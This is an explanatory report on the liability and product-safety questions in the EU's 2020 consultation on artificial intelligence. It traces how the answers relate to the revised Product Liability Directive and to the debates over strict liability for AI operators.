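# Safety and liability in the EU's 2020 consultation on artificial intelligence

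## What the Commission asked in 2020 and who answered

In the European Union, the rules on compensation for accidents are mostly national, so someone injured by a machine in Germany sues under German law. The main exception is the Product Liability Directive (PLD) of 1985, which makes producers throughout the EU liable for damage caused by their defective products. When the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, began work on rules for artificial intelligence (AI), it had to find out whether this mix of national and EU rules would still compensate people harmed by AI systems.

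On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper with options for regulating AI in general, along with a companion report on safety and liability. The *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also covers robotics and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection). The Commission invited the public to comment on both documents by 31 May, and later extended the deadline to 14 June. Its results page, also titled *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), lists safety and liability as the last of three topics, after support for AI and future regulation.

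The 2020 report looked for gaps in product safety law and liability law. Product safety law is meant to prevent accidents. When accidents happen anyway, liability law compensates the victims and gives whoever has to pay a reason to be careful next time.

### Three routes to compensation

One accident can give a victim several claims, against different people and on different conditions. The European Commission used a car accident as its example in the 2020 report. The table compares the three routes for that example, based on the comparison in the Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), a staff document that assessed the options for a later proposal on AI liability.

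| Route | Whom the victim sues | What the victim must prove | Who can claim, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| National fault-based liability | The driver | Damage, the driver's fault, and a causal link between the two | Anyone, for any damage that national law recognises |
| National strict liability | The car's owner | Damage, and that the risk materialised: the car was involved in the accident | Anyone; the damage covered varies by country |
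| PLD | The car's producer | Damage, a defect in the car, and a causal link between the two | Private individuals, for death, injury, and damage to consumer property above €500 |

Fault means that a person fell short of the care the law expected. In a few member states the courts presume fault once the victim has proved the other conditions for liability. Strict liability does not require fault. National legislators impose it for particular dangers, such as cars, aircraft and nuclear power plants, usually on the ground that whoever benefits from exposing the public to a risk should pay for the resulting harm. The PLD also imposes strict liability, since the producer's conduct is irrelevant, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. The producer's liability ends ten years after the product goes into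 circulation.

After a real car accident, the victim rarely has to work through all this. EU law requires insurance for every vehicle, including autonomous ones, so the insurer pays first and can then reclaim the money from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. The PLD does not require producers to insure. Car accidents are therefore a favourable example for victims. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) points out that most connected technologies have no special regime, so a victim must rely on fault, the PLD or perhaps a contract. Proof is hardest under these routes.

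### Why AI strains them

The Commission had set up this group of independent experts in March 2018. Its New Technologies formation met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and examined six kinds of technology, including autonomous cars, smart homes, drones and blockchain. The experts concluded that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that certain features of the new technologies could leave some victims without compensation they ought to get. The Commission based the liability part of the 2020 report largely on that analysis.

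One of the experts' examples is a smoke detector that fails to sound during a fire. If the wiring is bad, an inspection may reveal it. If the firmware is at fault, someone has to analyse the code and check whether it suits the hardware. If the software has also changed since installation by learning from data, even a costly analysis may not explain what went wrong.

In the 2020 report, the European Commission described four such difficulties. One is complexity. Many devices, services and companies contribute to a smart home, so a victim may be unable to tell which of them caused the damage, or to afford an expert who could. Another is opacity. People may find it impossible to understand how a machine-learning system reached a result, and the company the victim wants to sue may hold the algorithm and the data.

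Autonomy mainly affects fault-based claims, which require that a person did something wrong. When no one has specified each step a system takes, it is unclear what the person relying on it would have done wrong. Autonomy also affects the PLD, since a product that keeps learning may no longer be the product that the producer tested. Connectivity exposes products to attackers. If a security weakness appears long after the sale, the producer can raise the PLD defence that the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation. A victim who never installed the safety update may lose part of the compensation.

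The Commission thought that existing rules could cope in principle, but that the difficulties together might leave people harmed by AI worse off than those harmed by older technology. It wanted both groups to have the same protection. It also had commercial reasons. Companies that cannot predict their liability may invest less and pay more for insurance, and selling across borders would become more expensive if each member state solved the problem in its own way.

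The problems discussed in the consultation were largely forecasts, and respondents were giving their opinion on accidents that hardly anyone had seen. In a footnote to its 2020 report, the Commission conceded that AI products mostly learn during training and, especially in healthcare, normally stop learning afterwards. In its impact assessment two years later, the Commission still knew of no court case in which the expected problems had arisen. It explained that most systems with the features behind these problems had not yet reached the market.

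The experts had recommended strict liability for anyone who operates a lawful technology that carries an increased risk to others, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. They also wanted courts to help victims with proof where the technology makes it unreasonably difficult, and in some cases to reverse the burden of proof, so that the defendant must disprove what the victim would normally have to prove. One such case was a failure to record data about the system's operation or give the victim access to it.

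In the 2020 report, the Commission turned these recommendations into open questions. It asked whether AI applications with a "specific risk profile" needed strict liability, whether to combine this with compulsory insurance, and whether to ease or reverse the burden of proof under national law.

Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the experts put too many kinds of applications under one heading and relied mainly on rules of evidence where substantive rules were needed. The first objection also applies to the 2020 report, which presents automatic lawnmowers, surgery robots and traffic management services as instances of the same problem.

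### The questions on the form

The online questionnaire, the European Commission's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, had three sections. The last dealt with the 2020 report and contained four closed questions:

1. Which risks from the use of AI should the law spell out further? Respondents could choose cyber risks, personal security risks, risks related to the loss of connectivity, and mental health risks.
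2. Should safety law consider new risk assessment procedures for products that undergo important changes during their lifetime? (Yes, no, no opinion.)
3. Should the EU amend the PLD to cover better the risks of certain AI applications? (Yes, no, no opinion.)
4. Do national liability rules need adapting for the operation of AI? (Yes, for all AI applications; yes, for specific AI applications; no; no opinion.)

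Neither strict liability nor the burden of proof appears anywhere on the form. These were the two matters of national liability law on which the Commission had expressly asked for views in the 2020 report, and someone who filled in the questionnaire without reading that report would not have learned that they were under discussion. Respondents who did know could raise them in the text boxes, most of which held 500 characters (roughly 80 words), or upload a position paper.

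The question on national rules was not quite neutrally worded either. The Commission asked whether the rules should change "to better ensure proper compensation for damage and a fair allocation of liability". This presented change as the way to get proper compensation, which few people oppose, and respondents who thought that national law already provided it had to answer "no".

The Commission raised the missing questions separately, in twelve webinars held from 8 to 12 June 2020, the last week of the consultation. The webinars included 18 hours of discussion on how to identify high-risk applications, who should bear strict liability for them, and how to help victims prove their case where liability depends on fault. According to the Commission's impact assessment, 211 people registered and 170 took part. Most came from the technology industry, including makers of medical devices, though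 consumer organisations, academics and lawyers were well represented. The webinars produced arguments but no vote count. They are still among the best evidence from 2020 on strict liability and proof, because the participants were at least all discussing the same question.

### Who answered

The Commission counted 1,215 replies to the questionnaire. Individuals sent 406, companies and business associations 352, civil society organisations 160, academic and research institutions 152, public authorities 73, and others 72. The civil society group included only nine consumer organisations. The Commission also received more than 450 position papers, some without a questionnaire. *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from AENEAS, an industry association that took part, gives a total of over 1,250 replies because it includes the standalone papers.

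The Commission hired consultants to analyse the written responses. Their report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), covers 6,667 free-text answers to 18 questions and 408 position papers. The consultants extracted up to three central points from each position paper, without fixing a list of topics in advance. They then searched every position paper for four topics that mattered to the planned AI Act, the EU's general law on AI: the definition of AI, the costs of regulation, the institutions to oversee it, and the requirements for high-risk systems.

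Liability was not one of the four. The analysts counted it only where they judged it to be among a paper's three main points, as they did for 52 papers, about one in eight. If an association discussed the burden of proof only on its fifth page, its view on liability may not have been counted. Renda and colleagues therefore ask readers to put "at least" before each of their numbers. The counts show that some respondents held a view, and roughly who they were, but they are a poor guide to how many shared it.

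### What the answers can show

Respondents broadly agreed with the Commission that there was a problem. According to the Commission's summary of the results, 68% were concerned that AI may make it harder for people who suffer harm to obtain compensation, and 91% wanted clear liability and safety rules. We can learn little from the second figure, because a company that wanted no new liability could also ask for clear rules.

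According to *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* (Wahl, 2020), 60.7% of respondents favoured revising the Product Liability Directive (PLD). On national liability rules, 47% wanted changes for all AI applications and another 16% for specific ones. The European Commission later combined these figures and cited 63% in the impact assessment. Support was 72% among citizens and 45% among companies. It was 60% among small and medium-sized enterprises, so support among larger companies must have been below 45%.

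These percentages describe the people who chose to reply, not a drawn sample, so the overall result depends on the mix of respondents. A third of the replies came from individuals, the group most in favour of change, and with fewer of them the 63% would have been lower. Respondents could also skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question, and figures for single groups rest on far fewer answers than the total. Not everyone outside the 63% opposed change, because "no opinion" was one of the options. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the overall figure. The 27-point gap between citizens and companies is hard to attribute to chance, and the higher support among SMEs is interesting because a small firm may be the victim of someone else's AI as easily as the defendant in a claim.

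The vagueness of the question is a more serious limit. A "yes" could come from someone who wanted strict liability for delivery robots, someone who wanted courts to presume fault, or a company hoping for a cap on damages. The question also left open who should adapt the rules. A respondent who wanted the German parliament to amend German law, but did not want a European directive, could also have answered "yes". In the impact assessment, the Commission claimed only that the results confirmed the need to examine EU measures on AI liability. The results can support that claim, but they do not show a preference for any particular measure.

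The Commission asked the missing questions in a second public consultation, open from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022. The first part, on the PLD, drew 291 responses, and 233 respondents went on to the part on AI. In that part, the Commission asked whether defendants should have to disclose technical information, whether the burden of proof should shift to them when a system is opaque, and whether the EU should harmonise strict liability, with or without room for stricter national rules.

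This more precise consultation drew far fewer replies, about a fifth of the number of questionnaire replies in 2020. Respondents to the AI part included 95 individuals, 63 business associations and 29 companies, but only seven consumer organisations, so one different answer from a consumer organisation would change that group's result by 14 percentage points. The impact assessment also reports one result inconsistently. In one passage, 45 of 85 business respondents agree that people harmed by AI may be less protected than other victims; in a later passage, the same 45 disagree. The later version fits better with the written submissions, in which many companies and business associations doubted that AI posed any special difficulty.

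## Product safety and the revision of the Product Liability Directive

Two of the four closed questions on the 2020 form concerned product safety, and a third concerned the Product Liability Directive (PLD). The subjects overlap because a product that breaks mandatory safety rules counts as defective under the PLD. Better safety rules can therefore help victims as well as prevent accidents.

### The safety answers

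Respondents could choose several risks that they wanted the law to spell out further. According to the Commission's summary of the results, 78% chose cyber risks, 77% personal security risks, 48% mental health risks and 40% loss of connectivity.

In its 2020 report, the European Commission explained why it had listed these risks. Much of EU product safety law is older than connected products. The Commission thought the general idea of a safe product already covered cyberattacks and lost connections, but few of the laws mentioned them, and most contained no binding requirements against cyber threats. One example was a children's smart watch that Iceland had reported to the EU's rapid alert system. Parents buy such watches to keep their children safe, and this one could not injure a child directly, but its security was so weak that a stranger could use it to track or contact the child.

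The example for lost connectivity was a fire alarm that goes offline and fails to warn anyone of a fire. On mental health, the Commission was concerned that humanoid robots, for instance in the care of older people, might cause lasting stress. The law defined safe products by their risk to health. Most people take health to include mental health, but the Commission wanted to make that explicit in the law.

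The consultation asked which risks needed more explicit rules, and 40% of respondents chose loss of connectivity. The others may still have thought the risk was serious, since anyone who believed that a fire alarm that failed to sound was obviously unsafe under existing law had no reason to tick the box.

The other safety question was about products that change after they are sold. A manufacturer assesses a product's risks before selling it, but the assessment may no longer fit if the product goes on learning or an update gives it a new function. In the consultation, 70% of respondents wanted new risk assessments after important changes to be considered in the law. Railway law already required anyone who modified a certified vehicle to follow a set procedure, with criteria for when the authority had to be involved. Makers of other products had to alert the authorities and act once they knew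 of a danger, but by then the product might already have hurt someone.

It is hard to trace any later safety law to these answers, which at most confirmed a course the Commission had already chosen. Its 2020 report had identified gaps in the General Product Safety Directive, the Machinery Directive and the Radio Equipment Directive before anyone had answered the survey. In 2021 the Commission proposed a General Product Safety Regulation and a Machinery Regulation, which both became law in 2023, and adopted cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment. In its 2022 impact assessment for the revised PLD, the Commission said that the two proposed regulations dealt with the safety risks of digitalisation, but it did not connect them with the survey. The documents link these laws to the 2020 report.

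### Is software a product?

Of the respondents, 60.7% favoured amending the PLD. The form gave no details of what the amendment might contain, but the Commission set out its doubts about the old text in the 2020 report. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a replacement, which became the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the revised PLD.

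The most basic doubt was whether software is a product. The 1985 directive applied to "movables", which could mean only things one can touch, and Austria and Belgium read it that way. In 2020 the European Commission thought that software controlling a machine could count as a component of the machine, but it was unsure about stand-alone software. This uncertainty could leave a victim with nobody to sue. If the owner of a domestic robot downloaded a module from another company and the module made the robot injure someone, the robot's manufacturer could argue that the robot was not defective when it was sold, and the software company could argue that it had never made a product.

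Article 4(1) of the revised PLD ends this argument by including software in the definition of a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information alone is not a product, so the publisher of an e-book with dangerous advice is not liable under the directive. A digital service, such as live traffic data in a navigation system, can count as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it.

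A victim can often choose whom to sue. If a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app that the buyer must download from another company's website, both companies are liable for damage caused by a defect in the app. Either may have to pay the full amount. A small software company can agree with the manufacturer of the overall product that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it, but the agreement cannot reduce the victim's compensation.

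Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds code from a volunteer's open repository into a robot and the robot injures someone, the manufacturer is therefore liable, but the volunteer is not. The exemption does not protect a company that supplies open-source software for money. It also does not protect a company that supplies the software in return for users' personal data, unless the company uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

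### Products that change after the sale

Liability under the 1985 directive depends heavily on the moment when the producer puts a product into circulation. Safety expectations at that time help determine whether the product is defective, and two defences refer to the same moment. The later-defect defence is that the defect arose afterwards. Under the development-risk defence, a producer escapes liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

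The later-defect defence made sense for a ladder, which the manufacturer no longer controls after the sale, but it makes less sense for a robotic lawnmower that receives updates for years. If an update in the third year makes the mower ignore obstacles, the manufacturer has caused the defect, yet it could still use the defence because the mower was safe when it left the factory. For this reason, the Commission suggested in its 2020 report revisiting the notion of "putting into circulation". It also asked how far producers should answer for what a product learns.

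The revised PLD makes the manufacturer's control decisive. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through another company. It also has control over components and modifications it consents to. Article 11 keeps the later-defect defence, but the manufacturer cannot use it if the defect comes from software, a related service or a substantial modification within its control. The mower's manufacturer would therefore be liable for the bad update.

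Under Article 7(2), courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

If learning or an update substantially modifies a product, the law treats it as a new product and the ten-year liability period starts again. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates a new or greater hazard. Smaller updates do not extend the period.

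The development-risk defence also survives, although consumer organisations had long wanted it abolished. They argued that a producer can insure against unknown defects more easily than a victim can. Industry replied that companies would hesitate to innovate without the defence. Both sides may have overestimated its importance, since it accounted for only 4% of rejected claims in the Commission's 2018 evaluation of the PLD.

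The wording of the new defence is not entirely clear. Article 11(1)(e) refers to the state of knowledge when the product came onto the market "or" during the period of the manufacturer's control, while recital 52 mentions only the period of control. The recital suggests that a manufacturer must keep up with research for as long as it can send updates. A court will probably have to settle this. Member states may keep existing laws that deny the defence. Finland and Luxembourg deny it for all products, while Spain, France and Hungary deny it for some, such as medicines in Spain and Hungary. New exceptions must be limited to particular types of product and serve the public interest.

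### Cybersecurity flaws and missed updates

In 2020 the European Commission was unsure how much protection against hackers the public could expect from a product under the PLD. Article 7(2)(f) of the revised PLD requires courts to take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account, and a vulnerability can make a product defective. Under Article 13(1), the manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act, such as a hack, together cause the damage. The manufacturer also cannot rely on the defence that the defect arose after the product was placed on the market if the defect is the lack of an update that was necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control.

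The revised PLD still does not require manufacturers to provide updates. Other laws may, but under the PLD manufacturers can stop providing updates at any time and pay compensation if someone is hurt.

Victims who ignore an update still have a weak claim. If the manufacturer offered the update and the owner did not install it, its absence is outside the manufacturer's control. A court may also reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was negligent. The Commission raised this problem in the 2020 report, and the new rules largely leave it unresolved.

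### Which damage counts

Article 6 extends the list of damage in two ways that matter for digital products. Personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. According to the recitals, the harm must be certified, affect the victim's general state of health and be such that it could require treatment, so ordinary distress does not qualify. Victims can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data, unless they use the data for professional purposes. Someone who can restore the data from a backup at no cost has not necessarily suffered a loss.

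Under the old directive, whether people could be compensated for lost data depended on the country. German law treats only physical objects as things, whereas Austrian law also includes intangible ones. In one Bulgarian case, a faulty hard drive had erased files from the claimant's computer. The court accepted in principle that the claimant could be compensated for the loss, but rejected the claim for lack of proof that the files had been on the computer.

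The revised directive also removes the €500 threshold for property damage. Most countries had let victims recover the whole amount once the damage exceeded €500, while others, including Germany, France and Italy, deducted €500 from every award. For injuries that are slow to appear, the directive extends the ten-year limit for claims to 25 years.

Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the revised PLD. If a stranger uses the children's smart watch to follow a child, and the child develops a medically recognised anxiety disorder, the family may have a claim against the manufacturer. If the stranger only reads the child's location, the family has to rely on data protection law or national law. The fire alarm is an easier case because Article 7(2)(i) requires a court to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed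 to do so. According to the recitals, a product may also be defective if it becomes unsafe when the internet connection fails. The internet provider is not liable under the directive for the lost connection.

### The arguments over revision

The main argument for revision was that the PLD put the cost of accidents on the wrong companies. If only hardware manufacturers are strictly liable, software companies have less reason to make their products safe, even where their code determines whether a machine is dangerous. Member states could not correct this within the PLD, because it fully harmonises the matters it covers. Businesses were not united against reform. In its impact assessment, the European Commission cited manufacturers of cars and household appliances who thought it unfair that they alone bore strict liability. Eurosmart, an association of the digital security industry, argued in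 a 2020 paper that the later-defect defence made strict liability meaningless for connected products.

Most of the industry objections that the Commission cited date from 2021 and 2022, so they respond to later plans, not the 2020 form. In 2021 BSA, a software industry association, said that the PLD covered only software physically embedded in a product when the product went into circulation, not later downloads. MedTech Europe, a medical technology association, thought that the PLD already covered software supplied separately. BSA and the German digital association Bitkom also argued that software companies cannot control how customers use their code. The Commission answered that the same argument would apply to any component.

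In the 2021–22 consultation, Google, the American Chamber of Commerce and others insisted that liability rules should stay technology-neutral. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, thought courts could deal with complex or opaque products case by case. Business Europe and several other associations asked for guidance on the existing directive instead of a new one. The Commission had already set up a group of experts to write such guidance in 2018, separate from the group behind the 2019 report on new technologies, but the experts could not agree on how far the PLD covered software and never finished. This is a serious problem for the case against revision, because even a technology-neutral rule can be unusable if companies and experts disagree about whether it applies to software at all.

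Industry continued to object in 2022. The *Joint Industry Letter on the PLD and AI Directive* (2022), sent in August by associations of start-ups and technology companies, supported legal certainty and asked for "balanced and proportionate" rules. After the Commission published its proposal, the technology industry association ITI repeated that the PLD was technology-neutral and that nobody had produced concrete evidence of its shortcomings. In *Product Liability*, a brief for the think tank cep, Harta and Mazzone thought that recognising software as a product would increase legal certainty.

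ITI's point about the evidence was reasonable. The 2018 evaluation found 798 court cases between 2000 and 2016, only one of which concerned new digital technology. The Commission took this as a sign that the PLD did not suit such products, but it could equally mean that the products had caused little harm or that companies had settled privately with victims.

The cost of the reform looks modest. The Commission estimated that its preferred option would raise insurance premiums across the EU by €4.35 million to €8.69 million a year, when producers were already paying roughly €330 million to €670 million a year by its figures to insure against liability under the PLD. These estimates are rough and based largely on interviews with experts, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for the reform to be a heavy burden on industry as a whole.

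### How much the 2020 answers mattered

The 2020 consultation is most clearly visible in the European Commission's *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and circular economy* (2021), the first outline of the reform, which cites the 60.7% as evidence of support. It bases its account of the main problems on the 2018 evaluation, which had already identified the uncertainty about software, the difficulty of proof and the €500 threshold. Finance Finland's *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a completed copy of the next questionnaire, also shows that the Commission wanted to confirm the problems found in 2018. The later PLD impact assessment does not include the 2020 survey in its account of whom the Commission had consulted.

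In the 2021–22 consultation, 94 of 168 organisations and 93 of 123 members of the public wanted new legislation for the digital and circular economy. That is 64% overall, close to the 60.7% who supported reform in 2020. Opinion was again divided, with 65% of business respondents opposing legislation.

The later questions were specific enough to compare with the final text. Among organisations, 78% wanted the PLD to cover software that controls how a product works, including about two-thirds of businesses. For software supplied separately, support fell to 56%, and the number of businesses in favour fell from 70 to 37. Many companies thus accepted liability for embedded software but not for separately supplied software, which the final text also covers. Liability for missing security updates also became law, supported by 70% of all respondents but only 31% of businesses.

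However, the revised PLD does not include everything that a majority of respondents supported. 60% of respondents wanted producers to be liable for damage to data, and 59% for data protection infringements. Only 18% of businesses supported each of these. The revised PLD covers data loss but not data protection infringements. This difference probably has more to do with existing law than with the survey, because victims of such infringements can usually claim under the General Data Protection Regulation. At a workshop in February 2022, the member states that spoke also agreed that the PLD should not deal with risks to fundamental rights.

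The revised PLD also applies one regime to all products, whereas the 2020 question was about "certain AI applications". The Commission considered easier rules of proof for particular technologies, but rejected them because an AI-enabled toothbrush may be simple and a chemical may be very complex. Most stakeholders in the later consultation also preferred one regime for all products. Industry therefore got the technology-neutral rules it had argued for, although it had used that argument to oppose the revision. The 2020 answers gave the Commission a useful figure when it began the reform, but the reform's content came mainly from the 2018 evaluation, the experts and the later consultation.

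### When the new rules apply

The revised PLD entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that come onto the market from that day. The original text covered only products marketed "after 9 December 2026", and the old directive continued to apply only to products from before that date, so neither covered products launched on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

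Products placed on the market before the changeover stay under the 1985 rules. Since liability under those rules lasts ten years, courts may have to apply both directives until late 2036 or beyond. If an update substantially modifies an older AI system after the changeover, the system will probably come under the revised PLD, because the law then treats it as a new product.

In September 2026, less than four months before the deadline, only three member states had transposed the revised PLD and twelve had draft laws (Baird, 2026). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with member state transposition*, a law firm's overview, identifies the three as Hungary, which adopted its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia, which followed in the summer of 2026. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland were among the countries with drafts, while France and Spain had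 none. A directive does not apply directly between a victim and a company, so where the new national law is not ready, courts have to apply the old one and interpret it in line with the revised PLD as far as they can.

Even if member states pass their national laws on time, the laws will not be identical. Article 3 forbids member states to provide more or less protection than the revised PLD, except where the directive allows it. One exception is compensation for pain and suffering and other non-material losses, which depends on national law. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), updated in August 2026, lists non-material damage among the areas where national rules were already diverging.

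## Strict liability for those who operate AI

The revised PLD makes it easier to hold producers liable, but only for defects. If a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian, the robot may have had a defect, its operator may have neglected to clean the sensors, or nobody may find out what went wrong. In the 2020 report, the European Commission therefore asked whether the operator, meaning the person or company controlling the robot's use, should have to pay regardless of fault.

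The Commission had in mind a small group of AI applications with a "specific risk profile", meaning those that could seriously harm life, health or property and that exposed the general public to this risk. Its examples were fully autonomous vehicles, drones, delivery robots, and services that direct traffic or manage power distribution. The Commission also asked about compulsory insurance modelled on motor insurance, which would pay victims even if the operator had no money.

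### Operators and producers

A producer is strictly liable under the PLD because its product was defective, whereas an operator would be strictly liable because using the product exposes other people to danger, usually for the operator's own benefit. The injured pedestrian would have to prove only that the robot caused the injury, and the operator would have to pay even if the robot had no defect. Operator liability could also help victims whom the PLD does not cover. If the robot breaks a shop window, the company that owns the shop has no claim under the PLD, but it could claim from the operator.

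As with cars, the operator's insurer could reclaim what it paid from the producer if the robot was defective. The European Commission added in its impact assessment that the producer might in turn recover the money from the software developer. A company that builds autonomous cars and runs them as a taxi fleet would be liable as both producer and operator.

### What the webinar participants wanted

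Strict liability took up much of the Commission's webinars in June 2020. Most speakers agreed that control should determine who counts as the operator. Some technology companies also wanted to consider who benefits economically, especially in dealings between businesses. The two tests can identify different companies as the operator. For example, a restaurant that hires a delivery robot benefits from it, but the company that steers and updates the robot remotely may have more control.

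Some participants therefore wanted to hold several companies liable for the full amount and let them divide it among themselves. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU rejected this in its answers to the European Commission's questionnaire. It wrote that more than one liable operator, or joint liability, "would not be workable". It also argued that nobody involved in making an AI system should be liable for problems they did not know about and could not influence.

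Participants wanted the EU to use "high risk" consistently in its AI rules, but several accepted that strict liability could cover fewer systems than the other rules for high-risk AI. Some suggested considering how autonomous a system is, since one that replaces a human decision is riskier than one that supports it. An organisation representing start-ups feared that strict liability would stifle innovation even if it applied only to high-risk systems. A European consumer organisation replied that people need effective redress whatever the level of risk.

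Participants disagreed most sharply about limits on liability. Several thought that strict liability required compulsory insurance and that insurers could not calculate their exposure without a cap on compensation. Medical technology companies supported caps. The car industry doubted that the EU could set them, because member states calculate damages differently. A lawyers' association warned that different national caps would encourage victims to sue wherever the cap was highest.

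Industry and lawyers also wanted defences, for example when the event was unforeseeable or the victim had failed to install a necessary update. As a compromise, some industry representatives proposed that operators should escape liability for cyberattacks only if they could show that they had met cybersecurity standards. Consumer representatives opposed all caps, thresholds and defences because they thought digital products already made compensation hard enough to get. With enough defences, strict liability would start to resemble fault-based liability, since the parties would again argue about what the operator should have done.

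### The European Parliament's plan

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a request for the Commission to propose EU legislation, which Parliament cannot do itself. Parliament attached a draft regulation and adopted the request on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The draft separates high-risk AI systems from all others. An annex would list every high-risk system, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. A system is high-risk if it operates autonomously and has a significant potential to cause harm that is random and goes beyond what people can reasonably expect. Operators of these systems would have to carry insurance, and they could not avoid liability by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted on its own. The only general excuse would be force majeure, an extraordinary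 event outside the operator's control.

For all other systems, liability would still depend on fault, but the law would presume the operator's fault. An operator could rebut this presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. However, the resolution would make an operator strictly liable if a system that the Commission had not yet assessed repeatedly caused serious harm.

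The Parliament also distinguished two kinds of operator. The "frontend" operator has some control over the risk and also benefits from the system's use. The "backend" operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. Both would be liable for the full amount, unless the backend operator already counted as a producer under the PLD. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2020), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, had recommended the simpler approach of holding the party best able to manage a risk strictly liable, so that victims would know whom to sue. It also recommended different rules for different technologies.

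This route would be easier for victims, but their compensation would be subject to low caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or serious non-material harm that leads to economic loss. Everyone harmed by the same operation of the system would share these caps. If a drone crashed into a crowd and four people each had €1 million in medical costs and lost earnings, each would receive only half. They could still sue the producer for the rest if the drone was defective. In the recitals, the Parliament justified the low caps by saying that they concerned harm to a single person, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that victims must share.

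### The figures from 2021–22

In the 2021–22 consultation, the Commission asked about strict liability for AI that poses serious injury risks to the public. Respondents could support full harmonisation, which would prevent member states from having stricter rules, or minimum harmonisation, which would allow them. They could also support both.

| Respondents | Support full harmonisation | Support minimum harmonisation |
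|---|---|---|
| EU citizens | 68 of 88 (77%) | 47 of 88 (54%) |
| NGOs and research institutions | 18 of 26 (69%) | 19 of 26 (73%) |
| Consumer organisations | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Companies and business associations | 28 of 84 (33%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

The European Commission puts support for full harmonisation among business respondents at 30%, but its own count is 28 out of 84, or 33%. In one passage of the impact assessment, it also implies that all seven consumer organisations supported minimum harmonisation, although three of them opposed it.

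Citizens and consumer organisations disagreed about full harmonisation, probably because the organisations had thought more about its consequences. Some member states have general strict liability for dangerous things or activities. Full harmonisation could abolish this protection where AI is involved, and the Commission gave that as a reason for preferring minimum harmonisation. It added that the Parliament had also opted for minimum harmonisation in the end, but this is true only of the lower-risk systems in the Parliament's draft, for which stricter national laws would have remained in force. For high-risk systems, the Parliament had expressly asked for full harmonisation.

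Businesses opposed minimum harmonisation by 70% to 14%, but only 42% opposed full harmonisation. If the same 84 respondents answered both questions, at least 24 of them opposed minimum harmonisation but not full harmonisation. These businesses seem to have objected more to different rules in each country than to strict liability itself. Smaller companies were more favourable. Almost all of the nine that replied supported harmonised strict liability, and associations representing mainly small firms were evenly split.

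The Commission nevertheless wrote that "a clear majority of business stakeholders opposed strict liability". The figures support this for minimum harmonisation, the only kind the Commission was considering, but most business respondents did not oppose full harmonisation. The Commission's statement fits the position papers better, since almost all companies and business associations that submitted one argued against harmonised strict liability. Some said AI was no more dangerous than other technologies, some that the dangerous uses did not exist yet, and others that national strict liability was sufficient. The few supporters wanted it confined to a handful of high-risk cases, with limits on the types of damage or EU-wide exceptions.

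### Why the Commission chose to wait

In its impact assessment, the Commission scored each of three options on six criteria, from −5 to +5, and added up the scores. The table also shows how much the Commission expected liability insurance premiums across the EU to rise each year.

| Option | Content | Extra premiums per year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help victims with proof | €5.35–16.1 million | 24 |
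| 2 | Option 1, plus strict liability for professional operators of certain AI | €8.89–26.82 million, or €12.44–37.57 million with compulsory insurance | 21 |
| 3 | Option 1, plus a later review of strict liability and compulsory insurance | As option 1 | 24 |

Businesses in the EU were already paying about €42 billion a year for general liability insurance, and even the highest estimate would have added less than 0.1% to that, so cost did not decide between the options. Option 2 scored 3 points instead of 4 on legal certainty, coherence and proportionality, and matched the others on everything else.

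Strict liability for operators lost the point on legal certainty because the Commission could not yet define precisely which technologies it should cover. A precise definition matters especially for compulsory insurance, since companies need to know whether they may operate without insurance. On proportionality, the Commission did not know whether victims would still need strict liability once their claims became easier to prove.

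The objection on coherence is harder to answer. Someone injured by a delivery robot would no longer have to prove fault, but someone knocked over by a human courier normally would. The Commission aimed to give victims of AI the same protection as other victims, and strict liability would give them more. Its supporters can reply that a robot's behaviour is much harder to explain in court than a courier's, so the robot's victims may be less protected if the same rules apply to both.

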